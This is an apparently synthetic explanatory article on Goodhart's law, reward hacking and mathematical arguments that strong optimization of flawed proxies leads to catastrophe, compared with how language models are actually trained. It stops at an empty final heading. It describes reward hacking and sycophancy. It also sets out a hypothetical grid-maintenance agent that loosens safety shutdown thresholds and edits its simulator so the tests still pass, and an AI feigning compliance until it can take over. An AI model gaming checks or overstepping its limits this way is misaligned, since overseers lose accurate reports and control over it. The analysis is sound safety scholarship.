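# How strongly AI training optimizes, compared with what Goodhart catastrophe arguments assume

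## Background: proxies, Goodhart's law and how language models are trained

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize the measure. Some arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe build on this law. According to these arguments, developers cannot write down everything people want, so they train an AI system on an imperfect measure of it, and a powerful enough optimizer of that measure will reach extreme outcomes that score very well but are terrible for people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, do learn partly by optimizing imperfect measures. But this optimization starts from a model of human text and usually changes that model by a limited amount before developers stop it. If it is weaker than the optimization the arguments assume, their conclusions may not apply to these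 models.

### Policies and rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a recent mathematical version of the argument, in terms that also fit ordinary training. The true reward is a function that assigns each outcome a number according to the designer's preferences. It is too complex to codify, so the AI system optimizes a proxy reward, a different function that only approximates it. A proxy reward can be as simple as the number of software tests a program passes, or it can be a neural network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. Nobody can directly measure the true reward for a real system, so in experiments researchers often use a second, "gold" reward model in its place.

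A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is more useful here to think of the policy as giving a probability to each complete response to a prompt, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

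### Imitation: pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in a large body of text, mostly from the web, given the tokens before it. Training lowers this loss, summed over the text:

−Σ ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

The model does best by giving high probability to whatever people wrote. There is no reward at this stage, and answers are not rated as better or worse. The result is the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and calendar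 facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on prompts paired with good responses. Developers count the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to answer users rather than predict what they will ask. The parameter updates are also smaller. For OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, the peak learning rate (which scales the size of each update) was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. The model is still trained to match a fixed set of texts, written by people or, increasingly, by other models.

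Both stages train the model by imitation. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that evaluate an agent's actions directly, as imitation does, from "consequentialist" objectives, which evaluate the outcomes of those actions. Their results about catastrophe concern consequentialist objectives.

### Human preferences: reward models and RLHF

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to state what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes advantage of this. Developers collect many prompts, each with two responses and a person's choice between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer, so that it produces a single score r for a prompt and response. The standard version, after a statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, turns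 two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

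The score is the proxy reward. The reward model that produces it approximates the raters' choices, and those choices approximate what the raters want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of grasping it. Something similar can happen with text. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who felt they were both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert thinks preference data can reinforce such behavior if they give supportive answers too much weight relative to accurate ones.

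With a reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring responses become likelier. Then the cycle repeats with fresh responses from the changed policy. In the standard setup each response counts as one action and earns one score. The prompt comes from a dataset, and nothing the model writes affects the next prompt. The policy also starts from a capable pretrained model, whereas in classical reinforcement learning it starts from random parameters. The usual objective is to maximize the average, over prompts x and responses y, of

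r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference. Developers set its strength with β.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

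The sum runs over every possible output y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always answered A, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, always answering A would give a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and if it had given A a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite. So the divergence depends on how unusual the new behavior was for the old policy, and does not measure whether that behavior is good. It is also not a true distance, because its value can change when P and Q are swapped, as it does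 in the first example, from 0.37 to 0.51 nats.

A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy in training and averaging the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities. The differences add up over the tokens in a response. An average of 0.01 nats per token, barely noticeable at any one token, comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

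Reinforcement learning against a reward model can reach a stage, called overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward has peaked and is falling. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook's web edition, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy never quite matched the true reward. For instance, the model may repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend.

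### Checkable tasks: RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses much the same loop but replaces the reward model with a program. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are short checks that given inputs produce the right outputs. Some setups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of whatever led to success. RLVR can, according to Lambert, involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually makes only one or two passes over its data. Many RLVR recipes also omit the KL penalty, partly because developers consider a checking program harder to overoptimize than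 a reward model.

A checker's verdict is still a proxy reward. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out, or solve the problem in a way the user would not have wanted.

Developers combine these stages in different orders and proportions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the template for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs and a short RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relied more on RLVR. It was trained briefly on worked reasoning examples, then with RLVR "until convergence" on a range of benchmarks. DeepSeek next fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, largely filtered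 from the model's own output, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined checkable tasks and preferences.

Several 2026 recipes go further. They first train separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train one final model to match all of them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Having several stages makes it harder to measure how strongly training optimized the final model, because the KL divergence from the last stage's reference policy leaves out the effects of earlier stages.

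### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it to control things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Gao and colleagues later worked out what each would look like in language model training.

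Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, picking the options with the highest proxy values also favors errors that inflate the proxy. In language model training, the reward model overrates some responses by chance, and reinforcement learning favors those along with the good ones. When the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four types, since in this simple model a higher proxy value still means a higher expected true value.

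Extremal Goodhart arises because the proxy and the goal may be correlated over the ordinary range but not where the proxy is extreme. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the policy learns to write answers far longer than any rater saw, at lengths where more words no longer help. This can happen because the fitted relationship was only ever approximate, or because the world behaves differently outside the familiar range. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which the proxy and the goal are correlated and each follows a bell curve, except that every point outside a large ball around the center is discarded. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value, drawing more points at first improves both the proxy and the goal. With enough draws, however, the boundary determines the result more than the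 correlation does, and the chosen point lies near the edge of the ball, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is back at its average.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be both good and long. A reward model may then learn to reward length itself, and the policy learns to pad its answers. Unlike in the extremal example, where length helped up to a point, length itself never made these answers better.

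Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that exploits someone's reliance on the proxy. In training, that agent could be the policy itself, if it deliberately manipulated whatever produces its score. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because the models were not powerful enough, and they warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models were.

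The catastrophe arguments rely mainly on extremal Goodhart. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward out of all those available. The exact maximum of a flawed proxy over such a large set tends to lie at an extreme point that nobody intended, which is called edge instantiation. Marklund and colleagues accept that most reward hacking in the earlier literature is benign. In their account, the danger comes from "extraordinary competence", and random or simple behavior is safe. Other arguments rely on adversarial Goodhart and concern the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system does what people want only while it is too weak to take over.

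The extremal version depends on how much optimization is applied, as well as on the proxy being flawed. In the ball example, the proxy stays the same, but a moderate number of draws yields a point that is good by both measures, while an astronomical number yields one that is good only by the proxy.

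## What the catastrophe arguments assume about optimization

### Strange solutions at the maximum

The catastrophe arguments began as thought experiments about what a very capable agent would do with a simple goal. They share a pattern called edge instantiation. In the Arbital wiki article *Edge instantiation* (2016), Yudkowsky expected this pattern to affect almost any utility function that people might write down or teach. A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function does.

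The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because making as many smiles as possible means making each one as small as possible. He credits the AI researcher Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. So the trouble comes from maximizing as well as from vague instructions. A random pick from everything that counts as a smile might well be an ordinary smile, but the highest-scoring option is likely to be strange.

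Yudkowsky also expects simple fixes to fail, and he tries several on an agent whose task is to fill a cauldron. If more water always scores higher, the agent floods the workplace. If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. If the designer gives a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having extra machines keep refilling the cauldron. If the designer tells it to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, flooding the workplace still qualifies, and the component that proposes plans might favor flooding for an unrelated reason, such as saving disk space. So an agent that isn't a maximizer as a whole can still flood the workplace if one stage of its thinking optimizes strongly.

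The Arbital article names two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a capable agent could have almost any goal, so it will not pursue what people meant unless someone builds it to. The second is that human values are too complex to write down in full. The argument also depends on capability, and Yudkowsky considers the problem "much less severe" for agents that are not advanced. A weak agent with the smile goal can only make people smile in ordinary ways, so its developers see a system that works. The agent finds the molecular option later, when it can search more widely. Yudkowsky sees three ways out: an objective that covers everything people care about, an agent that optimizes only to a limited degree, or an agent that avoids large impacts. He regarded limited optimization as an open problem.

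The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "perverse instantiation". In the retelling on IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. The programmers could forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, but Bostrom thinks it would find another perverse way to reach its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the chapter, lists perverse instantiation among "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and leave no chance to try again. Such a failure can happen only if somebody first builds an "unprecedentedly competent agent".

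### Objectives that leave something out

Examples like these show that an extreme maximum is possible, but not when to expect one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result about flawed objectives that leave out some of the things people care about. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and human utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot changes the world to raise a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes.

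Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero. Utility is then highest when each value is 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, the system that maximizes it ends with about 7.07 for each of those and zero for the other two, for a utility of about 14.1.

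Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this happens to omitted attributes in general. If the robot's optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, so their main theorem adds two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to infeasible or undesirable states (formally, certain sets of states are compact), which diminishing returns on each attribute can produce. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimization ends at or below that level.

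The theorem holds whatever algorithm the robot uses, as long as the proxy stays fixed and the robot optimizes it completely, meaning that it reaches or approaches the highest proxy utility available.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. He considers a world with two values, happiness and beauty, that cannot fall below zero, and a proxy that counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, because beauty cannot fall far enough to cancel out the extra happiness. So the theorem doesn't establish that optimization does harm when the lower limits are high. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly fail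 even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth also notes that the result concerns the long run and gives no rate for the damage.

Relaxing the assumptions changes the conclusion substantially. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitably chosen proxy makes every gain in proxy utility a gain in true utility. The human can also monitor the robot and revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resources in the current state. If the robot never wastes resources, any increase in proxy utility close enough to the starting state then also increases true utility. The human has to revise the proxy or stop the robot before it leaves that region, so the robot must not move too quickly or resist correction. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice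 in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

A wrong value for a single state can also lead to disaster, even when the agent's values leave nothing out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. The agent's values match theirs on the first three settings, but it values the collision at 1, so with enough optimization it always chooses the crash. One such error is also enough in a larger finite world where people consider no state perfect. For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues build a proxy by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state. If the spike is thin enough, the proxy passes any test of average agreement short of perfection.

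They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist. Their model has no probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, so it can't estimate how often training would produce one. They call the spike "not particularly natural", and neural networks seem to favor simple functions. They also define catastrophe in the limit as optimizing power goes to infinity.

### Two baselines and a threshold

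In a March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues instead examine how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before it is safe to optimize fully. To answer this, they must distinguish a catastrophe from a merely imperfect result, which they do using two baselines.

The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward that a policy can earn if it contains no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network, which falls over and lies there. The robot is useless but harmless, so V₀ roughly represents the world before anyone deploys an AI. The primordial value, V̄, is the value that results when a fully competent agent optimizes a reward function unrelated to human preferences. If the same robot were superintelligent and maximized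 the score that a random network gives to camera images, it might rearrange the world into something that no person would recognize or want. On a scale where true reward runs from −1 to 1, they assume that V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They place a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

One example used in these arguments is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing tests in a simulator. An agent that takes random actions would struggle to get a single change accepted. A superintelligent agent might loosen the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, since these account for most outages, and edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a serious blackout. The designer could add a rule against each of these tricks,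 but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

The same authors have since revised their approach. In a later paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, called a definition from an early version of the March paper "problematic". It measured catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, and that depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. Their new definition starts from the baseline value, V∅, which is the value if nobody deploys the agent. They compare this with the orthogonal value, V⊥, the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η if

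V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, one very simple distribution fills every cell with a random block. This destroys the player's city, but the result is still better than a city designed to horrify its owner. In a small grid world with exactly calculated values, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase would lose little value on this scale. The new definition of catastrophe doesn't presume that a misaligned maximizer would cause one. The theorem from March uses the older baselines.

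### How much a safe objective has to specify

Theorem 1 in the March paper gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. If the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

Bern(p) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability p, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when a competent agent optimizes an unrelated goal. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p_att is the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

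The KL factor measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is one in a million, it comes to about 9 bits. The bound multiplies this by the attainability factor, 1/p_att, because identifying one safe outcome is of little use if the agent cannot reach it. The objective must also rank the fallback outcomes correctly. If any particular outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the objective needs to cover about a million outcomes, and the bound rises to about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte.

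A toy version of the proof shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose each conceivable outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe and a 1 in 100 chance of being attainable. We deal the outcomes at random into 100 piles and draw one, whose outcomes are the attainable ones. The agent takes the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, this outcome is safe only 1 time in 1,000. Raising that chance to one half takes about 4 bits of information about the pile. But the designer has to fix the proxy before the draw, and because the rewards are independent, information about one pile doesn't help with another. The designer therefore needs about 4 bits for each of the 100 piles, or about 400 in total. A policy chosen at random can still be safe nine times out of ten, because the toy model allows the proportion of safe policies to be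 much higher than the proportion of safe outcomes. The proof does not derive this gap between the two baselines, which is an assumption of the model.

The bound's size in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, where an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might take millions or billions of terabytes. But the KL factor grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. It reaches terabytes only if the odds against a safe outcome are something like 2 to the power of several trillion. If large regions of the outcome space are safe, the factor is far smaller, even when each outcome takes terabytes to describe.

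It is also unclear how much information real proxies contain. A million choices between two answers carry at most a million bits about people's preferences, if the pairs themselves carry none. But a reward model usually starts as a language model, trained on human text that contains a great deal of evidence about what people want. That information also counts toward the bound.

The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, because anyone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too. Theorem 2 therefore divides the outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true reward. Knowing one group's reward still gives no information about another's. The bound has the same form as before, but uses the attainability of a whole group instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help very little. In an environment without randomness,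 if similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members.

Much of the argument depends on this last condition. A broad group such as "the grid stays on and its safety systems keep working" contains a huge number of futures, and a competent agent could probably reach at least one of them in almost any environment. The attainability factor for that group would be close to 1, and the bound would shrink to little more than the KL factor. So the size of the problem depends heavily on how far preferences generalize, and Marklund and colleagues leave forms of generalization other than this extreme one to future work.

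### Goldilocks' Law

If full optimization requires too much information, the designer can optimize less. Marklund and colleagues analyze an agent that starts from a distribution P₀ over the best uninformed policies and maximizes expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from P₀. This is the same kind of tradeoff as the KL penalty in RLHF. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each policy by an exponential of its proxy reward and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

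P(π) ∝ P₀(π) · e^(λ · expected proxy reward of π)

They interpret λ as optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at P₀ and earns the contemporary value. Under Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, the agent can earn more than the contemporary value with some λ above zero and some proxy within the designer's bit limit, however few bits that limit allows. The only condition is that some starting policies have a chance of being better than others in the true environment.

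The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. At λ = 0, true value rises with λ at a rate proportional to the variance in true value across the starting policies. That variance is positive, so a little optimization pressure helps even when the proxy is mostly noise. Combined with Theorem 1, this means that if the proxy contains too little information to be safe under full optimization, true value first rises above the contemporary value as λ increases, then eventually falls to catastrophe.

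The railway junction shows the whole curve with simple numbers. Cross and colleagues use the same exponential formula as one example of an optimizer. Suppose the starting policy chooses the crash one time in a million and divides the rest of its probability equally among the three safe settings. Applying the formula with the agent's flawed values gives:

| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
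|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 99.9% | less than 0.001 |

Every row uses the same proxy, which gives the crash the highest reward. Up to a λ of about 50, more pressure mainly moves probability from the slower safe settings to the best safe one. Above that, the crash's slightly higher proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, begins to outweigh its tiny starting probability. The starting policy matters as much as λ. The crash would already have a 70% chance at λ = 10 if the starting policy gave all four settings equal probability, and it could not occur at any λ if its starting probability were zero.

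Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a good level of optimization pressure exists for some proxy. It does not locate that level or show how wide the safe range is. Optimizing a different proxy could do harm from the start if its errors run against the true reward. The theorem also starts from uninformed policies, whereas a language model enters reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge about the world and people. That knowledge may make sensible responses more likely at the start, but it may also help the model find ways to exploit the reward.

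Marklund and colleagues connect the theorem to the common practices of keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early. They interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. These limits also cap how much good the system can do, so the researchers hope for methods that reduce the risk without reducing capability.

### The assumptions, one by one

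The arguments share several assumptions, although not every argument needs all of them. Each can fail in a way that weakens the conclusion.

- The agent maximizes exactly, or comes arbitrarily close. With limited pressure, the proofs of catastrophe no longer apply, and the same flawed proxy can produce good results, as it does in most of the railway table. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the case that no realistic training process fully satisfies its objective, because of errors of approximation, estimation and optimization. It still concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization, since falling short of the maximum does not guarantee staying in the safe range.
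- The objective is fixed, and it scores outcomes. If people can revise it in time, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a slow and efficient robot can keep improving the world. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent could go on learning preferences while it acts, which would spare the designer from having to specify everything at the start. Imitation, which scores actions, falls outside their theorems.
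- The agent can choose among a vast set of outcomes. With few options, a designer could inspect them all and correct the proxy wherever it is wrong. A small set may also lack any catastrophic option, as with Yudkowsky's weak agent that can only make people smile in ordinary ways.
- The agent knows its environment. In the March model it knows the probability of every outcome under every policy. An agent without that knowledge may aim for an extreme outcome and miss. If it knows nothing at all, its performance cannot exceed the contemporary value, but it also lacks the competence to do great harm.
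- The rewards of different outcomes are independent. When preferences generalize, each piece of information about them covers many outcomes. The attainability factor can then shrink toward 1, although the KL factor may still be large. This assumption belongs to Theorem 1 and, between groups of outcomes, to Theorem 2. Yudkowsky's argument and the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do without it.

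### The objection that real training is different

Current training meets few of these assumptions in full, so every theorem above could be true without any of them describing it. Standard RLHF scores each response on its own and keeps the model near its starting point. Developers also change the objective between training runs when they notice a problem.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give a broader reason for optimism in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). They emphasize that developers have "white box" access to a neural network, meaning they can read and change all its parameters, choose everything it learns from and control its rewards. Nobody has that kind of control over a human child or employee. In their view, training shapes the agent's motives directly, rather than handing a finished goal to an agent that then searches for the best way to satisfy it. Belrose says the argument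 applies even if future AI does not resemble a language model, as long as developers align it with white-box methods. Belrose and Pope estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic.

Defenders of the catastrophe arguments can reply that their conclusion was always conditional. Marklund and colleagues claim only that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe, and their theorems imply that weak or tightly constrained systems will be safe and even useful. Both sides therefore expect current models to behave well. Yudkowsky made the same point when he argued that patches that work on early systems would give developers false confidence.

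This reply protects the theorems from today's evidence, but it also limits what we can conclude from them about today's systems. None of the theorems identifies a level of capability at which the danger begins. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, which is that developers typically stop training early and then deploy a model with frozen parameters. Such a model is not explicitly optimizing any objective, although it might behave as if it were. They leave the question of when a frozen system is safe to future work.

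## How to measure how hard a pipeline optimizes

Marklund and colleagues express optimization pressure as a single number, λ, which corresponds to 1/β in RLHF. This number describes only where training would end if it ran to completion, which limits its use for comparing pipelines. An RLVR recipe with no KL penalty has β = 0 and therefore an infinite λ, but its developers stop training after a finite number of steps. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If developers multiply every score by ten, the same β restrains the policy only a tenth as much.

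Researchers can therefore measure what training did, either by how far the policy moved from the reference policy, in KL divergence, or by how much proxy reward it gained. They can also count the training steps or the compute used, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. KL divergence has the most mathematics behind it, including limits on what any policy can do within a given number of nats of the reference policy, but it is easy to misread.

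### KL divergence as a count of selection

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". To see why, suppose someone samples responses from the reference policy until one passes a test that a fraction s of them pass. Each passing response becomes 1/s times as likely, and all others become impossible. KL divergence is the average log of this ratio under the new distribution, so it equals ln(1/s). If one response in 22,000 passes, the KL divergence is about 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Each additional nat corresponds to a test about 2.7 times as strict.

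Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, replace each response's score with its rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, the rank of a single random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The highest of n ranks lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is the derivative of that, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence averages the log of the ratio of the two densities over the new distribution:

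KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du

The last integral equals −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 1,000 the result is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats. Going from 5.9 to 10 nats therefore requires 60 times as many samples.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always returning the better output, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula grows without limit. The formula fails here because the n samples contain many duplicates. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most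 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long text but can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

The number also depends on the choice of divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to several other divergences. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the best-of-n policy, is at most n − 1 − ln n, which for n = 1,000 is 992 nats instead of 5.9.

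### The most reward that K nats can buy

Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can then raise the average proxy reward by at most

σ√(2K)

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. It relies on a general inequality: for any function f of the response, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the log of the average of eᶠ under the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the reference average, where t is any positive number. For a bell curve, the log of the average of eᶠ is t²σ²/2. Dividing through by t gives

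gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The exponential formula from Goldilocks' Law, with λ equal to this t, gives a policy that reaches the ceiling exactly. It shifts the whole bell curve upward without changing its width.

The ceiling on the gain is about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats and about 14 at 100 nats. Doubling the ceiling takes four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the ceiling for the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, is 3.44.

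Mroueh shows that the same form of ceiling holds for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and that no algorithm can exceed it. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K to the ceiling, and if extreme rewards are common enough, there is no ceiling.

The inequality also limits how far the average true reward can rise or fall. If the true reward has light tails under the reference policy, a policy K nats away cannot lower that average by more than σ√(2K), where σ is now the spread of the true reward. This would be a strong safety guarantee if anyone could check that the tails are light. But a true reward that includes a rare catastrophe has a long lower tail, and a σ estimated from ordinary responses would miss it.

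The amount of information a proxy contains about people's preferences limits how many nats of optimization are useful. Aouad and colleagues study a model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction a of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons in the preference data, K nats of optimization can raise true reward by at most σ√(2K) or σ√(2 ln(1 + 2aM)), whichever is lower. For 300,000 comparisons and a = 1, the second limit is the lower one above 13.3 nats. Optimizing beyond that point cannot raise the attainable true reward, although it can still raise the proxy. The independence assumption makes this limit stricter than it would be for a reward model that generalizes from one response to similar ones.

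### How likely a rare outcome can become

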